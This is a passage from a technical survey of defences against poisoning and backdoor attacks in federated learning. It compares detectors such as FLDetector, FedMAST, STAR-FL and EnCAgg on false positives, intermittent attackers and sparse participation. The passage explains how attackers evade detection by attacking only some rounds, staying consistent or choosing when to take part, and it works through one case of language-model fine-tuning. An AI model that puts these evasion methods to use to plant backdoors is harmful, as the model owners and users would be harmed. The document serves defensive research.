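FLDetector did better on FEMNIST, where each client has one writer's characters, than on CIFAR-10, which was divided artificially. A likely reason is that writers differ more in their handwriting than in which characters they write. Good results on naturally divided data therefore don't show that a detector works when clients lack whole classes.

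The tests in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* cover four datasets but only one level of skew, a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. They can't show whether FLANDERS gets worse as skew increases. They do allow a calculation of its false positive rate. With 20 attackers, 80 honest clients and exactly 20 flags per round, a precision of $P$ means that the server wrongly flags $20(1-P)$ honest clients, so

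$$\text{FPR} = \frac{20(1-P)}{80} = \frac{1-P}{4}$$

Under the optimised attack, this gives 22% on MNIST and 10.5% on CIFAR-10. Under the other three attacks, it is zero. FLANDERS also made no mistakes against the optimised attack on CIFAR-100, so detection at the same level of skew ranged from perfect to worse than guessing.

There is even less evidence for MUD-HoG. Gupta and colleagues tested it only at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.9, which gives clients mildly different data, and Rahman and colleagues used the same value. Neither test shows how the clustering step behaves when a few honest clients hold most of the examples of a class.

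### FedMAST: comparing updates with those accepted earlier

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes FedMAST, a detector that compares new updates with a baseline of updates the server has already accepted. An honest client can look odd in one round only because the server happened to select very different clients alongside it. A baseline from many rounds should be less sensitive to this.

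FedMAST first reduces each update to 22 numbers, such as its length, its angle to the round's average update and the share of its length in the network's last layer. For each number $x$, the server calculates how far the client is from the round's median:

$$z = \frac{x-\text{median}}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the data are Gaussian. If five clients have last-layer shares of 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.40, the median is 0.31 and the MAD is 0.01, so the last client has a $z$ of 6.1.

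The server then calculates three scores for each update:

- The round score measures how extreme the update's $z$ values are in the current round.
- The squeeze score looks at four pairs of numbers that an attacker should find hard to keep normal at the same time.
- The historical score measures how far the $z$ values are from those of previously accepted updates.

Normally the server rejects an update if at least two of the three scores exceed their limits. It also runs a separate test on each client's history. For several layers of the network, it measures whether the client's changes are concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. It keeps a moving average of each client's result and rejects clients whose changes are persistently more spread out than others'.

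This second test was essential against layer-wise gradient alignment (LGA), an attack that keeps each layer of a malicious update pointing in nearly the same direction as in honest updates. On its own, the test flagged 89% of the malicious updates, while none of the three scores flagged more than 1.8%.

Both parts can penalise honest clients with unusual data. The baseline combines all clients, so a client that is always unusual departs from it in every round. When the server builds the baseline during training, it also admits only accepted updates whose overall suspicion is no higher than the round's median. The baseline then describes the more typical clients and may understate how much honest clients vary. (In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the baseline came from 50 earlier rounds without attacks, which a real server may not have.)

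The limit for the moving average is either 0.5 or the 85th percentile of all clients with enough history, whichever is higher. When the percentile is above 0.5, about 15% of these clients exceed the limit, even if nobody is attacking.

### False positives in the FedMAST tests

Subramanian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them selected in each of 200 rounds. At a Dirichlet concentration of 0.9, with three attackers in each attacked round, FedMAST rejected 92% of the malicious updates under LGA but also 23.75% of the honest ones. It rejected all of the malicious updates and none of the honest ones in only 9% of the attacked rounds.

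They then repeated the test at concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and report false positive rates between 24.36% and 29.37%. They conclude that stronger skew leads to more false positives, but the increase isn't steady. For 0.3, the most skewed setting, they also report that five honest clients accounted for 8.27% of honest appearances and 28.26% of the false positives, and that the server rejected 82.98% of these clients' updates. The overall rate at 0.3 must therefore have been about

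$$\frac{82.98 \times 8.27}{28.26} \approx 24.3\%$$

This is at the bottom of the range, so the highest rate occurred at 0.5 or 0.7.

Fairness to clients depends more on how concentrated the errors are than on their average rate. At 0.3, the model learned from only about one in six of the five clients' updates, while the server rejected 19% of the updates from other honest clients. Accuracy fell only slightly during the attack, from 95.74% to 95.26%.

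The five clients' class mixes weren't unusually skewed. On average, their most common class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% for all clients. These five may have had an unusual combination of classes, or their updates may have differed for another reason. Subramanian and colleagues let honest clients use different learning rates and train for one to three passes over their data, so some updates could be about five times as long as others even with equal amounts of data. They suggest calibrating the detector for each client, which would help if the differences last. But it would let an attacker that is malicious from the start set its own standard of normal behaviour.

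They also tested FedMAST without its history, which shows the trade-off directly. Under LGA, removing the history lowered the false positive rate from 23.00% to 18.17%, but the share of malicious updates caught fell from 99.67% to 67.49%. Under the distributed backdoor attack, removing only the historical score had the opposite effect on honest clients, raising the false positive rate from zero to 9.10%. History can therefore either protect honest clients or count against them, depending on the attack. (These percentages cover only a window of rounds under attack, so they differ slightly from those for the full runs.)

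### Which results can be compared?

The table collects results from this section and earlier ones. FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

| Method | Data and skew | Attack | Malicious share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector with median | CIFAR-10, degree of non-IID 0.1 to 0.9 | Four attacks | 28% | Accuracy falls past a level that depends on the attack |
| FLDetector with median | CIFAR-10, degree of non-IID 0.5 | A Little is Enough | 28% | FPR 15%, FNR 7% |
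| FLDetector with median | FEMNIST, by writer | A Little is Enough | 28% | FPR 0%, FNR 0% |
| FLDetector | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | A Little is Enough | 20%, new attackers each round | FPR 20%, FNR 79% |
| FLANDERS | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | A Little is Enough | 20%, new attackers each round | FPR 0%, FNR 0% |
| FLANDERS | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | Optimised | 20%, new attackers each round | FPR 10.5%, FNR 42% |
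| FedMAST | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.9 | LGA | 30% of each round | FPR 23.75%, FNR 7.73% |
| *FLAME* | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.9 | LGA | 30% of each round | FPR 26.16%, FNR 50.29% |
| FedMAST | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.3 to 0.7 | LGA | Probably 30% of each round | FPR 24.36% to 29.37% |
| MUD-HoG | MNIST, Dirichlet 0.9 | Sign-flipping, noise and label-flipping | 27.5% | All attackers found, no FPR given |

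The FedMAST and *FLAME* rows at 0.9 can be compared because both methods were tested against the same attack with the same clients. Comparing the FedMAST rows with each other also gives some idea of the effect of skew. Most other comparisons are unreliable, even between rows with the same dataset.

The methods count different mistakes as false positives. A false positive by FLDetector is normally a client that the server removes permanently, while one by FedMAST is a single rejected update. At a rate of 24%, FLDetector would remove about a quarter of the honest clients, while FedMAST would reject about a quarter of each honest client's updates if its errors were spread evenly. The tests with new attackers each round also gave the server the number of clients to flag, for both FLANDERS and FLDetector. The FLDetector tests by Zhang and colleagues and the FedMAST tests did not.

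The Dirichlet values aren't directly comparable either. Subramanian and colleagues report the normalised entropy of their clients' class mixes, which is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a single class. At 0.3 it averaged 0.62, which matches the expected value if each of the ten classes has the full concentration of 0.3. The formula in the FLANDERS paper divides the concentration among the classes. If the code follows the formula, its 0.5 gives each class 0.05, and the expected entropy is 0.23. The FLANDERS clients would then have had much more skewed data than the FedMAST clients, although a concentration of 0.5 would normally mean less skew than 0.3.

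### The cost of misjudging the number of attackers

Robust rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers, and so does FLANDERS if it keeps a fixed number of clients. Chen and colleagues found that, in theory, the error can grow without limit if this estimate is too low. An estimate that is too high increases the lower bound given earlier, and increases it more when the data are more skewed.

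The test used CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean, which here drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values. The attackers sent large random numbers. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

| Actual attackers | Attackers tolerated | Dirichlet 0.1 | Dirichlet 1 | Dirichlet 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
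| 4 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

Setting the tolerance one below the number of attackers ruined the model at every level of skew. With four attackers and a tolerance of three, an attacker's value survives whenever all four attackers' random values lie on the same side of the honest ones. This happens for about one parameter in eight, which was enough to cause the failure. A subtler attack would probably do less damage, because the surviving values would be smaller.

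Setting the rule to tolerate more attackers than were present hurt performance much more when clients' data differed widely. With no attackers, a tolerance of four lowered performance by about 2 points at concentrations of 1 and 10, but by 17 points at 0.1. At this tolerance, the rule drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter, and with strong skew those values contain much of what the model could have learned from unusual clients.

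At 0.1, a tolerance of four gave higher accuracy with four attackers than with none. The rule easily removed the attackers' huge values, and because these counted towards the fixed number of values it drops, it kept 8 of 12 honest values instead of 8 of 16. The lower bound increases with the number of attackers, which suggests lower accuracy, but it describes the worst case rather than an attack with obvious noise.

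The same choice applies to a detector that always removes a fixed number of clients. MUD-HoG's clustering step always flags at least one client, which amounts to assuming at least one targeted attacker. The FLANDERS tests without attackers don't measure the harm of removing honest clients, because under the stated rule the server keeps as many clients as are honest and so would have kept all 100.

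The table also allows a rough estimate of when protection is worthwhile. At 0.1, tolerating four attackers costs 17.1 points if there are none and gains 44.6 points if there are four. If these are the only two possibilities, protection raises expected accuracy when the chance of an attack is above

$$\frac{17.1}{17.1+44.6} \approx 28\%$$

At a concentration of 1, the same calculation gives 3%.

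## What if attackers change their behaviour over time?

Gupta and colleagues assume that malicious clients attack in every round, as do Zhang and colleagues in their theorem about FLDetector. Many tests also follow this pattern. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* chose 20% of the clients once per run and had them attack from the first round.

Real attackers can stop and start, and so can faults in honest devices. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) gives as examples machines that fail for a while and software updates that accidentally open or close a security hole.

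### Attacking in one round out of three

Suppose an honest client's update has a component of 1 along the median's direction, and a sign-flipper attacks in every third round. The sign-flipper's components repeat as 1, 1 and −1, so their average over any three consecutive rounds is 1/3. This is positive, so the attacker always passes MUD-HoG's test for sign-flippers.

However, the client's net contribution to the model is also positive. It adds 1 over three rounds, while an honest client would add 3. If a client flips its sign in a share $p$ of rounds, its average is $1-2p$, so its contribution is harmful only if it attacks in more than half of the rounds. Sending longer malicious updates doesn't let the client do harm undetected, because the short history includes their full length. With components of 1, 1 and −3, the average is −1/3 and the server flags the client.

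FLDetector's prediction errors behave very differently. The table covers the case where the honest gradient stays constant, so the server predicts that each client will repeat its last update.

| Client | Repeating pattern of updates | Short history | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always flips its sign | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flips every third round | 1, 1, −1 | 1/3 | 2, 0, 2 |

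A client that flips the sign of its gradients intermittently evades a detector that averages them over time, but not one that predicts each update from earlier ones, because the prediction error is large both when the attack starts and when it stops.

A long gradient history still helps the server detect a client that flips labels only in some rounds, but less than it does for one that flips them in every round. If the client attacks in a third of the rounds, the shift in its summed updates is a third as large, and the server needs nine times as many rounds to distinguish that shift from noise. A client that rarely participates also gives a detector too few observations, as *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) proves for detectors that examine each client separately.

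More rounds don't help if the attacker's shift is smaller than the lasting differences between honest clients. In the earlier MUD-HoG example, suppose the two label-flippers attack in a third of the rounds and otherwise send (1.0, 0.1), like a typical normal client. Their long histories would then be about (9.8, −0.7) instead of (9.5, −4). Dividing the clients into two clusters with the label-flippers alone in one would give a total squared distance of 10.4. Putting normal clients B and C and the unreliable client in the smaller cluster would give 6.8, the lowest possible, so the server would flag those three honest clients and keep both attackers.

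### When does it matter if the server misses an attacker?

If a client sometimes flips the sign of its gradients but still contributes positively overall, failing to detect it mainly slows training, provided the attacks are spread out. A late burst of attacks, as in the SafeguardSGD tests, can ruin the model even if an average over all of training hides the burst.

Backdoors are different because honest updates don't necessarily undo them. In softmax regression, each image's contribution to the gradient is a multiple of the image. Suppose the trigger is a bright patch in a corner that is black, with pixel value 0, in every ordinary image. An honest client's gradient for that corner's weights is then exactly 0. Each malicious update strengthens the link between the patch and the wrong class, and honest rounds leave that link unchanged. In a deep network, honest training may weaken the backdoor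 because the same weights also process ordinary images, but it won't necessarily remove the backdoor.

Tests in *STAR-FL*, which proposes a defence by Tabassum and Wu, show that occasional poisoning can be enough to plant a backdoor. The tests used 20 clients with IID data, half of whom took part in each round. The attackers, 30% of all clients, poisoned their data only in every third round, by adding a plus-shaped trigger to images of one class and changing their labels. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 100% of the relevant Fashion-MNIST images and 77.5% of those in CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy stayed within about half a point of the accuracy without attackers, so it would have given little sign of the attack.

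Missing even a few attackers can matter because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a single malicious client can plant a backdoor when the server uses plain averaging.

### FLDetector against periodic attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who were active for 50 rounds out of every 100, starting in round 50. They used MNIST and kept the 28 attackers, the data skew and the four attacks from their main tests. The server didn't know when the attacks would start or stop.

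The attackers' average suspicion score rose quickly at the start of each attack and fell back to about the honest clients' level after it ended. Honest clients' scores moved in the opposite direction, because the scores of all 100 clients always add up to 1. If the attackers' average rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the honest clients' average must fall to

$$\frac{1-28\times0.02}{72} \approx 0.006$$

A falling score therefore doesn't mean that a client's own updates have become more predictable.

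FLDetector identified malicious clients around round 60, about ten rounds after the first attack began, which matches its ten-round window. The server expels clients when it first flags them, so it wouldn't help them that their scores later returned to normal. But each attack lasted five times as long as the window, so the test doesn't show how well FLDetector detects short attacks.

In another test, attackers using the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 weakened their attack to look less suspicious. Detection accuracy fell as they prioritised evasion more, but their backdoor rarely worked because their updates had become less effective. The server's use of the coordinate-wise median doesn't explain this result on its own, because the ordinary scaling attack succeeded on 91.2% of images in the same setting without FLDetector. The test covers only one attack and one dataset, and a server using plain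 averaging might be less well protected.

### STAR-FL: comparing a client with its own past

Tabassum and Wu designed STAR-FL for backdoors and tested it mainly against attackers who poison only some rounds. The server keeps a moving average of each client's updates:

$$R_{\tau,i} = \beta R_{\tau-1,i} + (1-\beta)\nabla_{\tau,i}$$

The server then calculates the cosine similarity between $R_{\tau,i}$ and the client's latest update. A low similarity suggests that the client's behaviour has changed. To set the threshold for a low similarity, the server estimates how the similarities are distributed and flags the smaller of the groups that appear.

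The average that Tabassum and Wu call a prediction already includes the update it is supposed to predict, which makes changes harder to see. If the past average and the new update have equal length and are at right angles, their similarity should be 0, but the formula gives 0.11 with $\beta=0.9$ and 0.71 with $\beta=0.5$.

The server also compares clients with one another. It takes the last-layer part of each client's update, reduces it to two numbers, and uses K-means to split the clients into two clusters. It treats the cluster whose members are more alike as suspicious, because attackers planting the same backdoor should send similar updates.

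After removing suspicious updates, the server counts how many clients' updates would increase each parameter and how many would decrease it. If the two counts differ by no more than a threshold of 3 or 4, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the average. For instance, if ten clients split six to four, the counts differ by 2, so the server reverses the change.

The table shows overall accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. Malicious clients make up 30% of the total and poison every third round. RLR (robust learning rate) is an existing method that uses a similar vote on each parameter.

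| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.3 / 100 | 78.1 / 77.5 |
| Median | 91.3 / 77.4 | 72.4 / 66.0 |
| FoolsGold | 91.9 / 39.5 | 75.0 / 71.3 |
| RLR | 91.0 / 48.6 | 74.7 / 43.6 |
| STAR-FL | 90.0 / 3.6 | 72.6 / 4.1 |

STAR-FL stopped most of the backdoors but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.5 points compared with plain averaging. To find out which parts were responsible, Tabassum and Wu tested them separately with 10% malicious clients. These are the backdoor success rates in per cent:

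| Parts in use | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the client's past | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Comparison between clients | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Both comparisons | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Vote only | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Full method | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With so few attackers, the vote, which uses no history, worked about as well as the full method. With 30% attackers, the comparisons probably mattered much more, since RLR's vote alone let through more than 40% of the backdoors. But Tabassum and Wu don't test the two comparisons separately at that level, so it isn't clear how much the history helped.

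Another test suggests that much of the protection came from comparing clients with each other. When attackers poisoned every round and also disguised their updates, the backdoor's success rate was 3.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as before. A client's history should be much less useful against such attackers, because its past updates contain the same poison as its latest one.

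Skewed data weakened the defence. With 30% malicious clients and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5, the backdoor worked on 20.1% of the relevant images in Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% of those in CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy was 79.2% and 42.7% respectively. Tabassum and Wu don't report how many honest updates the server rejected. In their text, the server removes updates flagged by both comparisons, but in their pseudocode it removes those flagged by either. If each comparison independently flagged 10% of honest updates, the server would reject 1% of them under the text's rule and 19% under the pseudocode's.

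### Momentum carries old attacks forward

With worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients, so an earlier attack may still affect what a client sends after it returns to honest behaviour. After $k$ honest rounds, the average from before those rounds still has a weight of $\beta^k$. With $\beta=0.9$, this weight is 35% after ten rounds. With $\beta=0.99$, it is 90% after ten rounds and 37% after 100.

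If different clients become malicious over time, there can be more contaminated averages than current attackers. Dorfman and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 17 clients, 8 of them malicious at any time, and chose a new set of attackers at random after a fixed number of rounds. After two draws, $1-(9/17)^2 \approx 72\%$ of the clients, on average, have been malicious at least once. If the running averages still include gradients from both periods, most of them are contaminated, even though most clients are currently honest.

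In the experiment, the attackers flipped the signs of their gradients and the server used the trimmed mean. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ still worked well when they changed every 20 rounds, but did worse when they changed more often. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because momentum averages over about 100 rounds with $\beta=0.99$ and about 10 with $\beta=0.9$.

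### Using more gradients instead of more rounds

Dorfman and colleagues' method, DynaBRO, reduces noise by collecting several gradients from each client within one round. In each round:

1. The server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients for the current model, using different examples.
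3. The server applies a robust rule to the clients' first gradients to get $\hat g^0$, to the averages of their first $2^{J-1}$ gradients to get $\hat g^{J-1}$, and to the averages of all their gradients to get $\hat g^J$.
4. It moves the model using

$$g = \hat g^0 + 2^J\left(\hat g^J-\hat g^{J-1}\right)$$

For example, if $J=2$ and the three results are 1.30, 1.10 and 1.05, the server uses 1.30 + 4 × (1.05 − 1.10) = 1.10. If $2^J$ is larger than the total number of rounds $T$, the server uses only $\hat g^0$.

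This technique is called multi-level Monte Carlo. The factor $2^J$ exactly compensates for the rarity of large $J$, so the intermediate terms cancel when averaged over all possible values of $J$. The expected result is the same as if every client had computed the largest allowed number of gradients. With $T=1{,}000$, that number is 512, but each client computes at most 14.5 gradients per round on average. Averaging 512 gradients makes the noise from honest clients about 23 times smaller, so attackers have much less room to hide a steady shift.

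DynaBRO's calculation uses nothing from earlier rounds, so it doesn't matter if the attackers change between rounds. This is consistent with Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem about methods without memory, because the permanent error in that theorem is proportional to the noise variance, which DynaBRO reduces by using more gradients.

Changes during a round are more dangerous, because the server multiplies the difference between two results by $2^J$. The server therefore checks whether the difference is larger than honest noise should produce. If it is, the server uses only $\hat g^0$. With this check, the average squared length of the gradient is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most about

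$$V\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{T}} + V^2\gamma\,\frac{D}{T}$$

where $V$ limits the noise in one gradient, $D$ is the number of rounds during which attackers change, and $\gamma$ depends on the number of clients and on how well the robust rule resists attackers. The second term doesn't slow training much as long as $D$ is no larger than about $\sqrt T$, or 100 rounds out of 10,000. Dorfman and colleagues also show that worker momentum can fail with a similar number of changes.

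On MNIST, the new method's accuracy stayed stable however often the attackers changed. On CIFAR-10, each of 25 clients could become malicious at random and stay malicious for a fixed time. When attacks were rare and short, with roughly 9% of clients malicious on average, momentum did slightly better than the new method. With longer or more frequent attacks, the average rose to about 33%, some rounds had a malicious majority, and the new method did much better than momentum. Each comparison used the same total number of gradients. The experiments left out the check for changes during a round.

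DynaBRO's theory assumes that all clients draw from the same data and that fewer than half are malicious at any time. It therefore doesn't cover honest clients with unusual data. The method limits the damage malicious clients do but doesn't identify them.

A server that keeps a history can try to exclude attacks from it. FedMAST, Subramanian and colleagues' backdoor detector, doesn't add updates to its history in rounds it flags as suspicious. This protects the baseline during short attacks, but the baseline can become outdated during a long one.

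### EnCAgg: starting from clients known to be honest

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who decide independently in each round whether to attack or send a genuine update to gain trust. The server judges each round separately and keeps no trust scores, so past good behaviour doesn't help an attacker. Instead, the server relies on knowing at least two specific clients that are always honest.

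The server reduces each update to two numbers and measures the distances between the known honest clients' updates. It uses one of the shorter distances as the radius for DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that MUD-HoG also uses. With five known clients there are ten distances, and the setting used in the tests selects the second shortest. The server then selects the cluster containing the known clients used to set the radius, or the nearest cluster if DBSCAN treats them as outliers. It keeps only the updates in that cluster that are within three times the radius of a known honest client's update.

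The server rechecks outliers because they may come from honest clients with unusual data. A small neural network generates artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster, and the server runs DBSCAN again. An outlier can join the cluster if the artificial points connect it to the cluster. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the remaining real updates.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging without attackers reached 82.0%. FLTrust compares client updates with one that the server calculates from its own clean data, and FLGuardian clusters updates layer by layer.

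| Method | A Little is Enough, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% | A Little is Enough, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| FLTrust | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

The percentages are upper limits, because attackers could behave honestly in some rounds. At 10%, EnCAgg was less than a point better than FLGuardian. Its large advantage at 60% depends on the known honest clients, which FLGuardian doesn't have. These tests used 20 clients, so at 60% only eight were honest. Under the paper's assumptions, the server would know two to four of them.

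Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how EnCAgg works. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% when 10% of clients were malicious and 94.7% when 60% were, compared with 73.1% for plain averaging at 60%. These figures must come from MNIST, since EnCAgg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower even without an attack.

Known honest clients can plausibly be found among a few hospitals with audited systems, but are much harder to find among millions of phones. They must also stay honest, because an attacker who takes over one of them could distort the radius and the choice of cluster. If all the known clients have similar data, honest clients with very different data may be too far away to join their cluster.

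### Why consistent behaviour doesn't prove honesty

A study from 2024 found that attacks that are consistent across rounds can defeat FLDetector. Steady label-flipping raises the same problem.

Tests that treat consistency as a sign of honesty can also become unfair to honest clients as attackers adapt. Suppose 20% of clients are malicious and 5% of honest clients fail a consistency test, perhaps because their cameras are faulty or their data have changed. The table shows what happens as more attackers pass the test.

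| Attackers who pass | Malicious share of clients who pass | Honest share of clients who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 29% |
| 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 21% | 100% |

When half the attackers pass, the test is useful, although more than a quarter of the clients it flags are honest. When attackers pass as often as honest clients, the test can't distinguish the two groups, and four out of five flagged clients are honest. If every attacker passes, the server expels only honest clients.

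A sudden change is still a good reason to examine a client or temporarily reduce its weight. Bhaskar and colleagues report that temporarily reducing a client's weight makes training more stable against attackers who adapt. But a consistent record shouldn't exempt a client from other checks, especially for backdoors, which can survive many honest rounds.

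## What does keeping a history demand of a real system?

A server can use a client's history only if the client returns often enough, keeps the same identifier, and sends updates that the server can read and store. In most tests of MUD-HoG, FLDetector and FLANDERS, every client reported in every round and the server saw every update. A company that trains a model on millions of phones can select only a small fraction of them per round, and it may have promised their owners not to look at individual updates.

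### Clients the server rarely sees

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* shows how sparse participation has to be before tests of individual clients fail. If each client takes part in a round with probability $q$, independently of other rounds, the chance that the server receives fewer than $m$ updates from it in $T$ rounds is

$$\Pr[K<m] = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{T}{k}q^k(1-q)^{T-k}$$

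MUD-HoG needs at least four updates from a client before it can firmly flag that client, because a firm flag requires two detections in a row and each uses an average of three updates. With 10% participation over 40 rounds, the chances of receiving 0, 1, 2 and 3 updates from a client are 1.5%, 6.6%, 14.2% and 20.0%. The server therefore could not firmly flag about 42% of attackers in that time. Bringing this share below 5% would take 76 rounds.

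Four updates are the minimum for a decision, and a reliable one usually takes more. If the attacker shifts its updates by $b$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of updates required is

$$K \geq \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate, $1-\beta$ is the chance of catching the attacker, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For the earlier example of a shift of half a standard deviation, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection require 32 updates. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the server knows which direction the attack takes.

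| Participation | Chance of fewer than 4 updates in 40 rounds | Average rounds until 4 updates | Average rounds until 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 | 32 |
| 20% | 3% | 20 | 160 |
| 10% | 42% | 40 | 320 |
| 5% | 86% | 80 | 640 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 400 | 3,200 |

An individual attacker who rarely takes part does less damage. But if a fifth of a large population is malicious, about a fifth of the updates in an average round are malicious, and the server has little history for the clients that sent them.

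### How gaps distort the history

Sparse participation also makes the histories harder to compare. In MUD-HoG, the long history is a sum, so a client that takes part more often has a longer vector. Suppose the seven clients that reached the K-means step in the earlier example took part in 10% of 40 rounds on average. Normal clients A, B and C were selected 2, 3 and 3 times, normal client D 8 times, and the other three 4 times each. Client D's long history is (8.8, 0.8), while no other client's first number is above 3.8. Putting client D in its own cluster gives a total squared distance of 9.2, compared with 31.2 for isolating the two label-flippers, so K-means would choose the first split and the server would expel client D because it took part more often than the others.

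The server could avoid this by dividing each sum by the number of updates, but an average of two updates is twice as noisy as an average of eight. With the short history, a client's last three updates usually come from rounds far apart at 10% participation, and other clients' updates come from different rounds. The common gradient changes between rounds, so it no longer cancels when the server compares clients.

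FLDetector's prediction gets worse the longer a client goes without participating. In the earlier scalar example, an honest client with a curvature of 3 had an error of 0.1 after the model moved by 0.1. If that client missed several rounds while the model moved by 0.5, its error would be 0.5, which is larger than the 0.4 error of a sign-flipper who hadn't missed a round.

When the server selects 10% of clients at random each round, FLANDERS can forecast the models of only about a tenth of those selected, because the rest did not take part in the previous round. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* acknowledges that FLANDERS then works much like Multi-Krum, and recommends it for systems with tens to hundreds of clients.

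The same paper tests random selection on MNIST with ten clients, two of them malicious. Accuracy was 75% when the server selected two clients per round, 83% with five and 92% with all ten. However, under the stated rule, the server kept only one client's model when it selected two, three when it selected five and eight when it selected all ten. Accuracy could have been lower with smaller selections simply because the model learned from fewer clients.

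### Comparing models instead of clients

*Model Multiplicity* proposes a method that doesn't need a long record of each client. The server trains several models at once, each with a different random selection of clients, and measures how far the models drift apart. If one drifts unusually far, the server looks for the attacker among the clients that trained it.

The tests simulated 100 clients fine-tuning a small language model, with 20%, 50% or 100% of them available in each round. The new method's area under the ROC curve was between about 0.7 and 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simplified version of FLANDERS ended near 0.55 with 20% of clients available and reached at most about 0.6 with 50%. Sparse participation was probably not its main problem, since making more clients available helped little.

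The new method also worked poorly when there were few attackers. With 20% availability, five attackers and three models, it isolated models in one of three runs of a slow-drift attack and in no runs with backdoors or scaled updates.

### When attackers are overrepresented in a round

Robust rules and medians rely on attackers being a limited share of the clients in a round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) calculates how often chance pushes that share too high. Suppose 30 of 200 clients are malicious (15%), and the server's rule is safe as long as attackers make up less than 33% of a round. If each client takes part with probability 2%, an average round has only four clients, and one attacker among three clients is enough to reach the limit. Attackers reach or exceed the limit in 21% of rounds that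 have any clients. The chance of at least one such round in ten is about 91%.

With 10% participation, an average round has 20 clients, and the same formula gives about 2%. Crossing the limit doesn't necessarily damage the model, because the damage also depends on the attack. But crossing it matters for MUD-HoG as well as for robust rules, because MUD-HoG detects sign-flippers by comparing them with a median client.

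Attackers who can choose when to take part don't have to rely on chance. If the 30 attackers take part in 6% of rounds and honest clients in 2%, the attackers' average share is about

$$\frac{30\times0.06}{30\times0.06+170\times0.02} \approx 35\%$$

These attackers also send the server three times as many updates, so a detector that keeps a history has some advantage here over a rule that doesn't.

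Maric and Abbas suggest that the server collect updates over several rounds until it has enough clients. In their simulation with 3% participation and sign-flipping attackers, waiting for at least eight clients prevented the late jumps in error, and initial training was about as fast as when using every round. With the delay, some updates come from older versions of the model, which would also complicate their use in a history.

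### Storage

MUD-HoG's storage doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that the server never runs into storage problems. That is reasonable for their 40 clients, but storage still grows with the number of clients and the size of the model. The table assumes a model with 10 million parameters at four bytes each, so one full vector takes 40 MB.

| Method | Kept for each client | Per client | 40 clients | 100,000 clients |
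|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUD-HoG, window of 3 | 4 full vectors | 160 MB | 6.4 GB | 16 TB |
| FLDetector | Its previous update | 40 MB | 1.6 GB | 4 TB |
| FLANDERS, window of 2 | 500 parameters from each of 2 rounds | 4 kB | 160 kB | 400 MB |

The FLDetector row follows from the method's prediction formula. The server also needs the last ten changes in the model and in the combined update, which add 0.8 GB in total. If clients skip rounds, the server must also keep older models to calculate how much the model has changed since each client's last update.

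FLANDERS needs so little space because of its sampling. But its matrix $B$ has an entry for every pair of clients in a round, so with 100,000 clients in one round, $B$ would take another 40 GB.

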